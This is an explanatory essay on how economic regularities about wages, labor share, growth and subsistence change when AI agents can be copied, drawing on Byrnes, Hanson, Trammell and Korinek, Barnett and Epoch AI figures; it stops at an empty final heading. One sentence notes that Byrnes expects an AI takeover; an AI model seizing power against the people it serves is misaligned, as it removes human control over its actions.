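# Which Economic Regularities Survive When AI Workers Can Be Copied

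## What it means to copy a worker

Economists treat labor as an unusual input. A firm that wants more machines can order them, but a new worker takes about two decades to raise and educate, can work in only one place at a time, and has skills that nobody else can use when that person is absent. Much of what economics teaches about wages, training, firms and growth depends on these facts, often implicitly. An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the file containing those weights can start a second agent, or a thousand more, with the same abilities as the first.

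How much copying challenges economics depends on what a second agent costs, and writers tend to treat several costs as one. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) likens agents to software, which a company can replicate at low marginal cost. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, describes "AI labor" that an owner can replicate almost instantly and scale up cheaply. Both descriptions are accurate for copying the agent's file, but a copy can't do any work until someone runs it on chips, which are expensive.

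### Training, duplicating and running

Training is the large cost, and a developer pays it once for each model. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) charts figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the most expensive training run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as the run behind GPT-4 in 2023. Developers also spend money on research before the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute (chips, data centers and the energy to run them) in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. None of this spending rises with the number of copies that later run.

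A developer that wants to stay competitive soon starts on the next model, so "once" needs some qualification. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for training and research and $2.7 billion on compute for running models. The total of $6.8 billion is not far from the $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure in the company's later prospectus, as reported by Kanchwala in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. So at least one leading developer was still spending more on making models than on running them.

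Copying a trained model costs almost nothing. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. At half a byte per weight, the file takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a consumer drive and transfers over a ten-gigabit connection in about seven minutes. Economists call a file like this a nonrival good because many people can use it at once without using it up.

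Running a model, unlike duplicating its file, uses chip time, as the same Epoch AI calculation shows. In the economic sense, a copy is one running instance. A rack of 72 linked chips serves many users from one set of weights, so an operator can add a copy on that rack without duplicating the file. Each copy does need its own share of computation and its own working memory, about 280 megabytes for a request of 8,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. With few users, the chips spend most of their time fetching weights from memory, and because one fetch serves everybody, another user adds little processing time. At around 870 simultaneous users, the chips' arithmetic becomes the limit. Total output then stops rising, and each new user slows down all the others. For requests of 25,000 tokens, which are closer to how agents work, the limit arrives at about 130 users. These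 figures are idealized, and Epoch AI's comparison with real hardware cut the rack's estimated output by more than a third, but the pattern does not depend on the exact numbers. Compute is rival, meaning that chip time used by one copy is unavailable to the others.

Copying the model file therefore costs almost nothing. Running one more copy also costs little while a rack has spare capacity, particularly if the operator has already committed to pay for the rack. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reported that Anthropic had $637 billion of computing commitments, with minimum payments regardless of how much capacity it uses. Once the racks are full, the operator must add a rack or run less of something else to make room for another copy. Developers met this limit in the spring of 2026. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported that OpenAI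 had dropped its video model Sora partly to free compute, and that Anthropic was metering use in peak weekday hours. Training uses the same chips, and Anthropic scheduled it around those peaks, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

*What fully automated firms will look like* argues that once there is one engineer of the highest class, the next copy "costs pennies", and that the cost of putting an AI in a given role is the compute it consumes. The two claims are consistent, but people often repeat only the first. In *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, Zhu (2026) formally separates an agent's inputs into physical compute, which is rival and finite, weights, which are nonrival, and training money already spent. Zhu argues that an agent is best understood as a technology that turns compute into labor, so the supply of agents can expand only as readily as the supply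 of compute.

*GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, makes a similar distinction between two uses of compute. Training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and the compute available for running it determines how many "digital workers" do them. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated their number in autumn 2025, when GPT-5 was current. It put the model's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day. On software tasks, GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to match a person's eight-hour day, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining this with a second conversion, based on the speed of human thought, gave a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The count covers only tasks the model could do. Although the interval is wide, the estimate shows that the supply of copies is large but finite and depends on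 the stock of chips.

That stock can grow much faster than a population. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, through more chips and better use of them, while the human population grows by about one percent a year.

### Software agents, emulations and robots

Much of the older writing on copyable workers, by the economist Robin Hanson among others, is about emulations, which are computer simulations of particular people's brains. An emulation would have all of the original person's skills, and presumably the person's wishes too, including a wish for leisure or for continued existence. It could replace that person in any desk job from the first day. A software agent, by contrast, has an uneven set of skills and replaces people task by task, and whatever it pursues comes from its training. Arguments about emulations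 that rely on full replacement or on human motives therefore need separate justification before they apply to agents.

The estimated number of digital workers depends on the counting method. Some earlier estimates divided a stock of compute by the computing power of a human brain. Epoch AI notes that this method would have given OpenAI about 100,000 workers in 2025, compared with 7 million when the estimate is based on what a model needs to finish a task.

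Copying a robot worker takes materials and time, even if its control software is free to copy, because a factory has to build its body. The simplest growth model in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) centers on how many machines a machine can build in a year. Software agents face a similar limit because they run on chips, which also have to be manufactured. But a chip is less specialized than most robots. The same chip can run an AI bookkeeper in the morning and an AI programmer in the afternoon, so a given stock of chips can move to whichever work pays best, while a welding arm would remain in welding.

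### How a competitive market pays an input

In the standard theory of wages, each input in a competitive market earns its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of it. Suppose a firm's hourly output is worth $10 × √(workers × machines). With 100 workers and 100 machines, it produces $1,000 an hour. A 101st worker would raise that to about $1,005, so the marginal product of a worker is about $5 an hour. A firm that paid $4 would lose its workers to a rival who could profitably offer more, and a firm that had to pay $6 would gain by employing fewer workers. The wage therefore settles at $5, and by the same reasoning so does the hourly rent of a machine.

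Now let copies arrive that do exactly what a worker does, and suppose that there is compute for 300 of them.

| Situation | Workers and copies | Machines | Output per hour | Pay per worker or copy | Rent per machine | Humans' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before copies | 100 | 100 | $1,000 | $5.00 | $5.00 | 50% |
| Copies arrive | 400 | 100 | $2,000 | $2.50 | $10.00 | 12.5% |
| Machines catch up | 400 | 400 | $4,000 | $5.00 | $5.00 | 12.5% |

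The wage halves at first because four times as many workers share the same machines. The return on each machine doubles, so investors build more, and once there are 400 machines the wage is back at $5. This recovery depends on the number of copies staying at 300 while the number of machines grows. That is an assumption in the example, and much of the disagreement among economists is about whether it would hold.

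The firm in the example has constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles output. Paying every input its marginal product therefore uses up the whole output, as each row of the table confirms. A copy's pay goes to whoever supplies it, and covers the rental of the chips and, in Zhu's treatment, a markup for the owner of the weights. A firm decides whether to run a copy by comparing its marginal product with its running cost, and the cost of duplicating the file doesn't affect the decision. If a copy cost $6 an hour to run, nobody in this example would run even one.

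The humans' share in the last column is the labor share, the fraction of total income that goes to human workers. It stays down after the wage has recovered, so the two measures can lead to quite different conclusions about the same event. How the share moves depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily one input replaces another when their relative price changes. When the elasticity is above one, the inputs are gross substitutes, and an input that becomes more plentiful takes a larger share of income. In the example, the elasticity between machines and work of all kinds is one, so work as a whole always earns half of income. The elasticity between humans and copies is infinite, so they split that half in proportion to their numbers.

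Real cases probably lie between these extremes. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) proves that, in its model, more AI lowers the labor share if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor is above one, and raises it if the elasticity is below one. With the paper's chosen parameter values, ten percent more AI raises output by about 1.4% and the wage by about 0.35%, but lowers the labor share by about one percent.

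Economists disagree about whether to count a copied worker as labor or capital. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) counts digital and human workers together as labor, which grows through investment at a given cost in compute and electricity per digital worker. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) models a stock of compute that runs agents with identical knowledge, and counts the compute's earnings as capital income. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) puts copies in a separate category because they work like labor but people own and accumulate them like capital. A "rising return to labor" in one model may therefore be a rising return to chip owners in another, although the choice of label does not change anyone's income.

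### The regularities and the facts behind them

Six regularities are at stake, each of which rests on something true of human workers that may be false of copies.

| Regularity | Fact about human workers on which it rests | How a copy may differ |
|---|---|---|
| The supply of and demand for workers set wages | People reproduce slowly, so a high wage does not soon bring forth more of them | Supply grows as fast as owners add compute |
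| More workers do not make labor worthless in the long run | Populations grow slowly enough for other inputs to catch up | Copies may multiply faster than the inputs they work with |
| The trained person earns the return on training | Nobody can detach a skill from the person who has it | Whoever holds the weights holds the skill |
| Firms stop growing at some size | Managers have limited attention, and employees have private interests | One model can fill many posts, possibly with one aim |
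| Growth in output per person and the labor share are roughly constant | Savings buy more machines but not more people | Savings buy chips, and chips run copies |
| Living standards escaped the pull toward subsistence that Thomas Malthus described | Output outgrew population | The number of copies may keep pace with output |

In the textbook account of wages, which Zhu takes as a starting point, the supply of labor depends on how households use their time and on the size of the population. Population barely responds to this year's wage. Immigration is the clearest example of how additional workers affect wages in the long run. Trammell and Korinek observe that if immigrants have the same mix of skills as natives, and returns to scale are constant, wages return to their original level once enough capital has accumulated to equip the larger population. They compare the arrival of humanoid robots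 to such an inflow. The comparison is fair as long as the inflow stops or slows, as immigration always has.

In 1957 Nicholas Kaldor identified two patterns, constant growth and a constant labor share, which economists call the Kaldor facts. Trammell and Korinek attribute them to the fact that capital accumulates along with output and labor does not. Labor is therefore the scarce input, so inventors can profit by making each hour of it more productive, and they have raised its productivity by about 2% a year in developed countries. If people save a steady fraction of income, capital and output then grow at the same pace as the effective quantity of labor, and the division of income between capital and labor stays constant. The argument fails if capital becomes a good enough substitute for labor to drive growth by itself.

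For training, the relevant idea is human capital, the knowledge and skill a person acquires through education and experience. Zeytoon-Nejad credits the idea's modern form to Theodore Schultz and Gary Becker in the 1960s. Like a machine, human capital requires spending now and brings returns later. But workers cannot sell or lend their human capital separately from themselves, and an employer who pays for training may lose the worker to a competitor. The limits on firms also result from facts about people. *What fully automated firms will look like* gives the example of Google's chief executive, who cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees and must rely on filtered reports from people whose aims may differ from the company's.

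Four of the six regularities (those on wages, additional workers, growth and living standards) depend on how fast the number of workers can rise. For copies, that depends on running cost and how quickly owners can add compute, which is rival. The other two regularities depend much more on the weights being nonrival. An agent that cost $500 an hour to run would not threaten most people's wages, but its owner could still use the same expertise in many firms at once, and no employee could take that expertise away by leaving.

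## Whether textbook principles can all hold at once

An AI agent does a person's work, but its owner can run more agents by ordering more chips from a factory. Economists have well-tested expectations about workers and about manufactured goods, and these conflict when something is both. In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes presents this conflict as a trilemma, in which three long-standing principles cannot all hold once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. By AGI, he means a package of chips, algorithms, electricity and remotely operated robots that can do whatever ambitious adults do, including founding companies and learning new trades. For the argument, he assumes free markets, the rule of law and no AI takeover, although he expects a takeover.

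### The three principles

Principle A is that an economy does not contain a fixed amount of work, so a newcomer need not take somebody else's job. The opposite belief is called the lump-of-labor fallacy. Wages may dip for a while when the population grows, but people find new uses for the extra workers, and labor keeps its value. Byrnes adds that its value may even rise, because dense cities are so productive.

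Principle B concerns experience curves, the tendency of a product's unit cost to fall as producers make more of it. If demand for socks quadruples overnight, socks become expensive until new factories open. The price then returns to about its old level, and practice and research may push it lower. Computing is an extreme case, with the cost of a standard computation falling by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, according to an estimate cited in *Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024).

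Principle C is the historical record, in which the world economy has never sustained growth anywhere near 100% a year.

Byrnes then asks what AGI would do to the price of chips, electricity and robots. Principle A implies that the price should stay high, because there will always be something valuable for the package to do, but under Principle B it should be low, because factories will produce more and more of the package at falling cost. If an hour of AGI work stays expensive, people can keep selling their own labor, as less skilled workers do today alongside more skilled ones. If it becomes cheap, they must compete with a substitute that Byrnes guesses would cost well under $0.10 an hour in compute and electricity, which is less than anyone could live on.

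### From two principles to very fast growth

Byrnes argues that A and B can both hold, but only if growth is explosive. Manufacturers profit by making more of the package whenever it sells for more than it costs to make, and entrepreneurs, including AGIs, profit by finding new uses for it whenever it sells for less than it can earn. Supply and demand therefore both keep growing, and the price at any moment depends on which is growing faster.

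Suppose, for example, that a package costs $20,000 to build and produces $10 of output an hour, after power and repairs, for 5,000 hours a year. It earns $50,000 a year, enough to build two and a half more. If the owners reinvest everything, the number of packages grows by 250% a year, and so does the economy once packages produce most of its output.

| Case | Yearly earnings per package | Cost to build one | Growth per year |
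|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both hold | $50,000 | $20,000 | 250% |
| A fails: extra packages find only poorly paid work | $5,000 | $20,000 | 25% |
| B fails: scarce materials make packages costlier | $50,000 | $200,000 | 25% |
| A and B both hold, but packages start out expensive | $50,000 | $1,000,000 | 5% |

Buyers might bid the price of a package far above the cost of building it. That would move profit from the owner to the manufacturer, who can also reinvest it, so growth depends on the building cost rather than the selling price.

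The last row shows a gap in the argument. A and B both hold there, yet growth is ordinary, because they describe which way values and costs move but not how far apart they start. If each doubling of production cut the building cost by a fifth, growth would take roughly sixty years to climb from 5% to 100%. To get explosive growth soon, Byrnes needs a package that is already cheap relative to what it produces. The guess of $0.10 an hour would help a lot, but Byrnes bases it on how much calculation a human brain does and leaves out the cost of the robots.

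Someone must also pay for the new packages. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* examines when owners of machines and artificial labor save enough to finance further automation by themselves. Until then, investment depends partly on savings from wages, which automation may be shrinking. This condition matters most when returns are modest. At the 250% return in the first row, owners who reinvested only a tenth of their earnings would still get 25% growth.

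### High or low compared with what

Some readers of Byrnes's post replied that A and B may not conflict, because a price is high or low only relative to something else. One of them said that A concerns a chip's price relative to the value it can generate, while B concerns its price relative to the whole economy. Suppose a chip earns $10 an hour in an economy that produces $10 million an hour, and more chips are added until the economy is a hundred times larger. If A is right, the chip still earns $10 an hour, but that has fallen from a millionth of the economy's output to a hundred-millionth.

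The reply removes the contradiction between A and B only in an economy that has grown enormously, so it does not change Byrnes's conclusion about growth. Byrnes largely agreed with another reader who made a similar point.

The choice of unit does not determine how much food and housing an hour's wage will buy, which is what people need to know. Byrnes acknowledged in the same discussion that getting from cheap AGI to starvation wages requires a further assumption, that AGI and human workers are substitutes. Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI will not make labor worthless*, rejects that assumption. Tabarrok argues that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI, so they can specialize and trade with it, and their productivity will rise as AI workers multiply. Byrnes had cited this post as an example of reasoning from Principle A alone. Tabarrok says history supports the argument but concedes that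 it is "not a mathematical deduction".

### What the words "labor" and "capital" assume

Later in 2025, Byrnes extended the argument to criticize how economics is taught. He argued that the words "labor" and "capital" superficially distinguish humans from non-humans, but also carry many unstated assumptions. Capital is a tool that somebody uses, and the world needs only so much of any one kind. If a trillion hammers appeared in a town, most would be worthless. Labor learns new tasks, organizes itself and starts companies. AGI would do all of that and be as reproducible as capital. An economist who thinks of AGI as capital will tend to expect it to make workers more productive and create new jobs, as earlier machines did.

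Byrnes also accused economists of expecting every market to settle at an equilibrium, treating GDP as a measure of how much the world has changed, and neglecting the possibility that a stronger party will take what it wants instead of trading for it.

Formal growth theory has an answer to the charge about capital. It defines capital as whatever people can accumulate by saving, and the economist chooses a number for how well capital replaces labor. Trammell and Korinek find that in standard models, the effects of AI can range from negative growth to permanently faster growth. The economist Pascual Restrepo has modeled AGI with a general production function, a formula that relates inputs to output. According to Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, Restrepo's answer is that growth can stop depending on human labor and follow the growth of computing resources instead. Growth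 theory also uses "equilibrium" more broadly than Byrnes's criticism does. A market can clear every day while supply and demand both keep expanding, and economists routinely study economies that never stop growing.

The criticism is stronger against economists' habits than against their models. Byrnes's evidence comes from conversations with economists and from their writing about AI. It can show that the habits exist, but not how common they are.

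Other critics complain that economists carry assumptions into a world with AGI without examining them. Most models assume that only humans consume, that people's preferences are fairly stable, that the state enforces property rights and that the parties in a market are separate and countable. More capable AI systems might change what people want, own property or merge with one another. One of these critics calculates that an analysis resting on ten such assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, would have only a 0.6% chance of holding. That figure is correct only if the assumptions are independent and any single mistake overturns the conclusion, but often a single mistake would not. For example, whether AI systems count as consumers has little effect on how fast chips can multiply, though it greatly affects who benefits.

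### Hardware and software in place of capital and labor

The economist Jakub Growiec accepts the complaint about categories and proposes different ones. In *Hardware and Software*, he and his colleagues start from the premise that producing anything takes physical action, which needs energy, and instructions, which need information. They write output as a function of hardware, which includes muscles, machines and chips, and software, which includes human thought and computer programs. Machines can replace muscles and programs can replace human thought, but production requires both hardware and software. The usual model of capital and labor is the special case in which machines do all the physical work and people do all the thinking.

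This division weakens the common argument that AI will create new jobs as the Industrial Revolution did. Machines then replaced muscle, and the economy needed more people in jobs that required thought. Growiec and colleagues call it "false comfort" to expect the same when programs replace thought.

The framework also separates software from hardware, which Byrnes treats as one package. Programs are nearly free to copy, so they can multiply until they fill the available compute. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, conclude that once AI can do every essential task, compute and robots will be the slowest-growing essential input, and their share of income will rise toward 100%. On this view, Principle B clearly holds for software, and the open question is how long chips and robots stay scarce. The framework can't answer that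 question because its production function leaves out raw materials and energy, which amounts to assuming they are free or too cheap ever to limit production.

Its forecasts also depend on the elasticity of substitution between human thinking and AI. While the elasticity is below one, AI is a tool and people remain essential, but above one they are no longer essential. In *The Hardware-Software Framework* (2025), Growiec expects this switch to come when AI can do every economically essential cognitive task, and expects growth to then speed up by perhaps a factor of ten. The historical data come from before any such switch. Growiec and colleagues found that in the United States from 1968 to 2019, software as a whole grew faster than hardware, but the accumulation of human skills contributed more to growth than digital software did.

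Dropping the old categories does not lead to any particular forecast. The economist Tyler Cowen also thinks they fit badly. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he describes AI as partly an increase in labor, partly in capital and partly in total factor productivity (output from given inputs). He doubts that the standard growth models will give reliable answers, yet expects AI to add only about half a percentage point to annual growth, which he calls "very much a guess". Restrepo gets growth driven by compute from the kind of production function that Cowen distrusts. They disagree mainly about how much human work AI can replace, and how soon.

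### How strong the historical record is

Cowen's caution rests partly on Principle C. He argues that American growth has rarely strayed far from 2% a year, and that anyone who can't explain why should hesitate to predict a very different rate. A participant in *The Great Inflection*, a debate about AI and growth in Asterisk, points out that electricity, industrial chemistry and computers are barely visible on a chart of US growth over more than a century.

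Growth has been less steady over the longer record. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) quotes a description of modern humans' first 99,800 years or so, when almost everyone lived on the equivalent of $400 to $600 a year. Income per person in the West then began growing at an unprecedented rate of about three quarters of a percent a year. An observer in 1750 who extrapolated from the earlier record would have ruled out the modern economy. The steady 2% growth also comes from a period when human labor was always the scarce input, so it is weak evidence about an economy where that is no longer true.

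Cowen's other reasons for caution do not depend on the record. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, regulators would still approve them at the old pace. Slow-changing sectors such as government take up a growing share of the economy as the efficient ones become cheap. When people and AI work together, the weakest performer, soon the human, may limit what the team achieves. In Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), Cowen says that stronger AI makes the weaknesses of other inputs matter more. Similarly, Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by the economist Charles Jones in which replacing all cognitive labor, half of the economy's inputs, raises GDP by only 19%.

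Most of these arguments concern an AI that still depends on people or does only part of the work. Byrnes's package includes robots and can run a company by itself, so Cowen and Jones are mostly questioning whether such a package will exist soon, not what would follow if it did. The argument about regulation would still apply, since a company run by AGI would also have to wait for a drug's approval.

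Cowen therefore avoids the trilemma by giving up much of Principle A. *Dare I call this the Lump of Intelligence fallacy* recounts his view that a large rise in population would not by itself drive growth, since populations have often grown without much innovation, and objects that demand for intelligence is probably unlimited. But unlimited demand does not guarantee a high price for each additional worker if the inputs that worker needs are scarce.

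Growth theory does not imply that all three principles hold at once. Added workers keep their value if machines and other inputs increase along with them, and costs keep falling if no scarce material prevents it. In a model where every input is cheap to reproduce, A and B hold but C fails. C can hold in a model with a lasting scarcity, but then A or B fails. The trilemma is therefore a good objection to a forecaster who uses A to predict wages, B to predict the price of AI and C to predict growth, but it does not refute either model.

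## The case that wages return to subsistence

If one necessary input, such as land or energy, stays scarce however much people invest, each added worker leaves less of it for the others. The first of Byrnes's principles then fails, and the economy comes to resemble the one Thomas Malthus described in 1798. Malthus argued that population can grow faster than output. In his account, when wages rose above what a family needed, more children survived, more people worked the same fields, and each new worker added less to the harvest than the one before. Wages fell until families could only just replace themselves. A better plow raised wages only until the population grew and pushed them back down.

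Wages rose above subsistence when output began to grow faster than population. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Robin Hanson cites estimates that world output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and about every 15 years in the industrial era. The human population has never grown as fast as industrial output, but the number of AI workers could, since the capacity to run AI agents has recently grown more than fourfold in a single year.

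### Investors in place of parents

Investment increases the number of AI workers, as births increased the number of human workers in Malthus's account. If N copies on a fixed plot of land produce 100√N dollars of output an hour, the marginal product of a copy is 50/√N dollars an hour. Investors add copies until this equals the hourly cost of running one. At a running cost of $2 an hour, they stop at 625 copies.

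| Situation | Running cost | Copies | Output per hour | Pay per copy | Landowner's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2 | 625 | $2,500 | $2 | $1,250 |
| Running cost halves | $1 | 2,500 | $5,000 | $1 | $2,500 |
| Productivity doubles instead | $2 | 2,500 | $10,000 | $2 | $5,000 |

When productivity doubles, investors run four times as many copies, and each still earns $2. Land is the one input that nobody can add more of, so the landowner earns four times as much as before.

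A person who does the same work as a copy gets the same pay. If 100 people working the land without copies would each earn $5 an hour, the arrival of copies that cost $2 an hour to run would lower their wage to $2. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, AI capital that substitutes perfectly for labor lowers its own rental rate as well as the wage. But a single investor is too small to affect either, so investors keep adding copies until the last one earns just enough to cover its cost.

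Installing a chip takes far less time than raising a child, so this adjustment could be much quicker than the one Malthus described. Wages also have no fixed floor, because the cost of running a copy can keep falling, whereas a family's basic needs stay much the same from year to year.

### Hanson's machine population

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out this mechanism for a whole economy in 2001. Output in his simplest model is

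A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02,

where A is the level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling all three inputs raises output by only about 70%, just as it would if some unlisted input were fixed. Labor includes people and any machines intelligent enough to replace them.

At first, machine workers cost too much for anyone to build. Ordinary computers make people more productive, and wages rise with output per person. As computers get cheaper, building a machine worker eventually becomes as profitable as building an ordinary computer, and from then on investors keep the two returns equal. A worker's yearly wage must then equal the yearly rent of a computer, which is its price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which the price is falling. If interest rates are steady, wages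 fall at the same rate as computer prices.

Hanson assumed that the human population grows by 1.5% a year, that general technology improves by 1% a year and that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of about 35% a year. Before machine workers arrive, steady growth is

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02), or 4.3% a year.

Afterwards, labor's exponent of 0.25 moves from people to computers, and growth becomes

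(1% + 0.27 × 35%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27), or about 45% a year.

Output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Wages halve every two years, which implies that the number of machine workers doubles roughly every ten months. Income per person can still rise rapidly if people continue to own a constant fraction of all capital.

Both results depend heavily on computer prices. If computer prices halved every four years instead, growth would be about 25%, and wages would take four years to halve. The fall in wages also requires a limit on how much better people are than machines at the jobs people do best. In a second version of the model, computers take over jobs one by one, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage. If that advantage is unlimited and rises steeply enough toward the hardest jobs, wages can keep rising. If buyers keep insisting on human service for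 work worth 5% of output, wages rise with the economy, and output doubles every 27 months.

The paper supported its growth figures by extrapolating from world history. The extrapolation gave a median date of around 2025 for the economy to begin doubling every one or two years, but that year passed without such a change.

Hanson later applied the same reasoning to brain emulations. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he suggests that the first emulation might cost billions of dollars and the millionth copy thousands or less. He notes that growth sped up about 250-fold when farming replaced hunting and gathering, and about 60-fold with industry. A third jump of that size would make the world economy double every week to month, though two earlier cases are weak evidence for a forecast. In a passage from his book on emulations, quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan at Econlib, Hanson predicts that competition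 among emulations would push their wages down to nearly the full cost of the hardware that runs them.

*The Age of Em* describes the society that would result. Emulations work most of the time because their wages are near subsistence, and most are copies deleted after a short task. Biological humans live comfortably on the margins of this society. Some of this depends on emulations having human minds, but the wage mechanism requires only that investors have a copy that can do the job for less than a person earns.

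### Land with a small share of income

Trammell and Korinek put the fixed input into the model explicitly. In their version, output is

A × F(K, L)^ᾱ × W^(1−ᾱ),

where W is land, standing for every resource that investment cannot expand, and F combines capital and human labor with constant returns to scale. Land's share of income is 1−ᾱ. If people save a steady fraction of income, capital grows at the same rate as output. Once machines can replace labor, F grows at that rate too, so the growth rate of output, g, satisfies g = g_A + ᾱg, where g_A is the growth rate of technology. Solving for g gives g_A/(1−ᾱ). With land's share at 5%, each percentage point of technological progress produces 20 points of growth. In the same model without AI, a fixed workforce and a capital share of one third would turn that point into only 1.5. Land therefore does not prevent very fast growth.

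The effect of technological progress on wages depends on which technology improves. If progress raises the productivity of people and machines equally and the two are perfect substitutes, wages stagnate, because savers add machines until the return falls to the minimum they will accept, and a worker is worth a constant number of machines. If only machines improve, wages are proportional to output raised to the power 1 − ρ/ᾱ, where ρ is one minus the inverse of the elasticity of substitution between people and machines, and ᾱ is one minus land's share of income. Wages then rise only if ᾱ is greater than ρ, which means that the elasticity must be below one divided by land's share. That threshold is 20 if land receives 5% of income and 5 if it receives 20%.

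So when land's share is small, people's wages fall only if machines are extremely close substitutes for them, and even then wages fall slowly as output grows. With perfect substitutes and a land share of 5%, output would have to grow a hundredfold to lower wages by 22%, and more than 500,000-fold to halve them. Pay fell much faster in the earlier example of the plot of land because the landowner received half of output.

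Trammell and Korinek also describe how wages could fall without any fixed factor. Suppose an economy has one sector run entirely by robots and another in which people work with equipment. When robots improve, owners move capital into robots and out of the equipment that makes people productive. If equipment earns a third of income in the human sector, wages rise only if people's productivity grows more than half as fast as robots' productivity.

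High wages offer no lasting protection either, because they attract investment that lowers them. Trammell and Korinek observe that if machines can do all work at some cost, rising wages will eventually make those machines profitable to build, even if the machines never improve.

### Copies that outrun other capital

If land's share is small, wages would fall to subsistence only in the distant future. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett 2025), an Epoch AI newsletter, describes something that could lower wages much sooner. Copies can multiply at least as fast as factories make chips, and the world's stock of compute doubles every few years. Doubling the American railroad network would take far longer because it requires planning and permits. If roads, factories and machines grow more slowly than the number of copies using them, wages fall and may not recover as they do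 after immigration.

This risk requires much less substitution than the risk from land. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, adding artificial labor lowers human wages when 1 − α − ρ is negative, where α is the share of income that other capital receives and ρ again measures how well artificial labor replaces people. If α is one third, this happens once the elasticity of substitution exceeds 3, compared with 20 when everything except land can expand. Wages are therefore most at risk of falling while copies are multiplying faster than the equipment they use.

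Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe a similar race between automation and capital accumulation. They divide work into tasks of differing complexity, and AI automates the simpler ones first. If enough very complex tasks always remain, wages may rise forever. If AI automates every task, wages in their calibrated model rise at first, then fall and stagnate at a low level. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise robust, but not the size of the later fall, which depends on how productive people would be in a fully automated economy. Economists cannot infer that from data on the present economy.

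Barnett is also unsure about the near term. AI workers could build infrastructure and do research, and the resulting progress might raise wages for many years after AGI arrives. He expects wages to fall eventually because technology has physical limits. If productivity grew by only 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress stops, adding copies leaves less land and energy for each worker, just as adding farmers left less land for each before industrialization.

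The floor under wages would then be the cost of the energy a copy needs, and Barnett expects a copy to need less energy than a person for the same output. People tire and lose concentration, so a copy that used as much energy as a person would still accomplish more. Copies might also bid up the price of land until growing food on it became too expensive for someone living on wages. Barnett thinks this could happen even if trade between people and AI benefited both, because a person can gain from trade and still earn too little to eat.

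Barnett guesses that human wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. The argument gives little support for the 100-year estimate. Productivity growth of 1% a year for a century multiplies output per unit of input by only 2.7, which is far from a physical limit. A forecast of below-subsistence wages this century therefore has to rely on much faster technological progress, or on the number of AI copies growing faster than other capital.

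### How scarce resources would stay

Trammell and Korinek doubt that a hard limit on resources will bind in the foreseeable future. Natural resources account for less than 5% of income, and that share is not noticeably rising. People use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers to the earth's surface. The rare-earth metals in electronics occur in low concentrations throughout the earth's crust, so anyone with enough energy can extract more of them.

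These figures are less reassuring if the economy grows as fast as the model allows. At 20% a year, output rises 5,000-fold in about 47 years, and energy use would reach the limit set by sunlight in the same time if it kept pace with output. AI could postpone that by producing more with less energy or by gathering energy elsewhere. The 5% share of income that goes to land and energy could also change. If machines can't easily replace land and energy, that share rises toward 100% as machines multiply, and wages then fall much faster than if it stayed at 5%.

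The claim that landowners will take the gains from AI also depends on what people do with their savings from cheaper goods. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models people who buy an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and everything else. Land rents rise only if automation reduces total spending on the automated good. Suppose automated entertainment becomes ten times cheaper. If people watch five times as much, they spend half as much on it and have more left to bid for land. If they watch twenty times as much, they spend twice as much on it, and land rents fall. In Song's model, however, copies do not use land, so it does not address Barnett's worry about food prices, which comes from computers and farms competing for the same sites.

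In Pascual Restrepo's model, total wages rise as compute expands. This result shows how much the Malthusian forecast depends on assuming that something else stays fixed.

### Laws against copying

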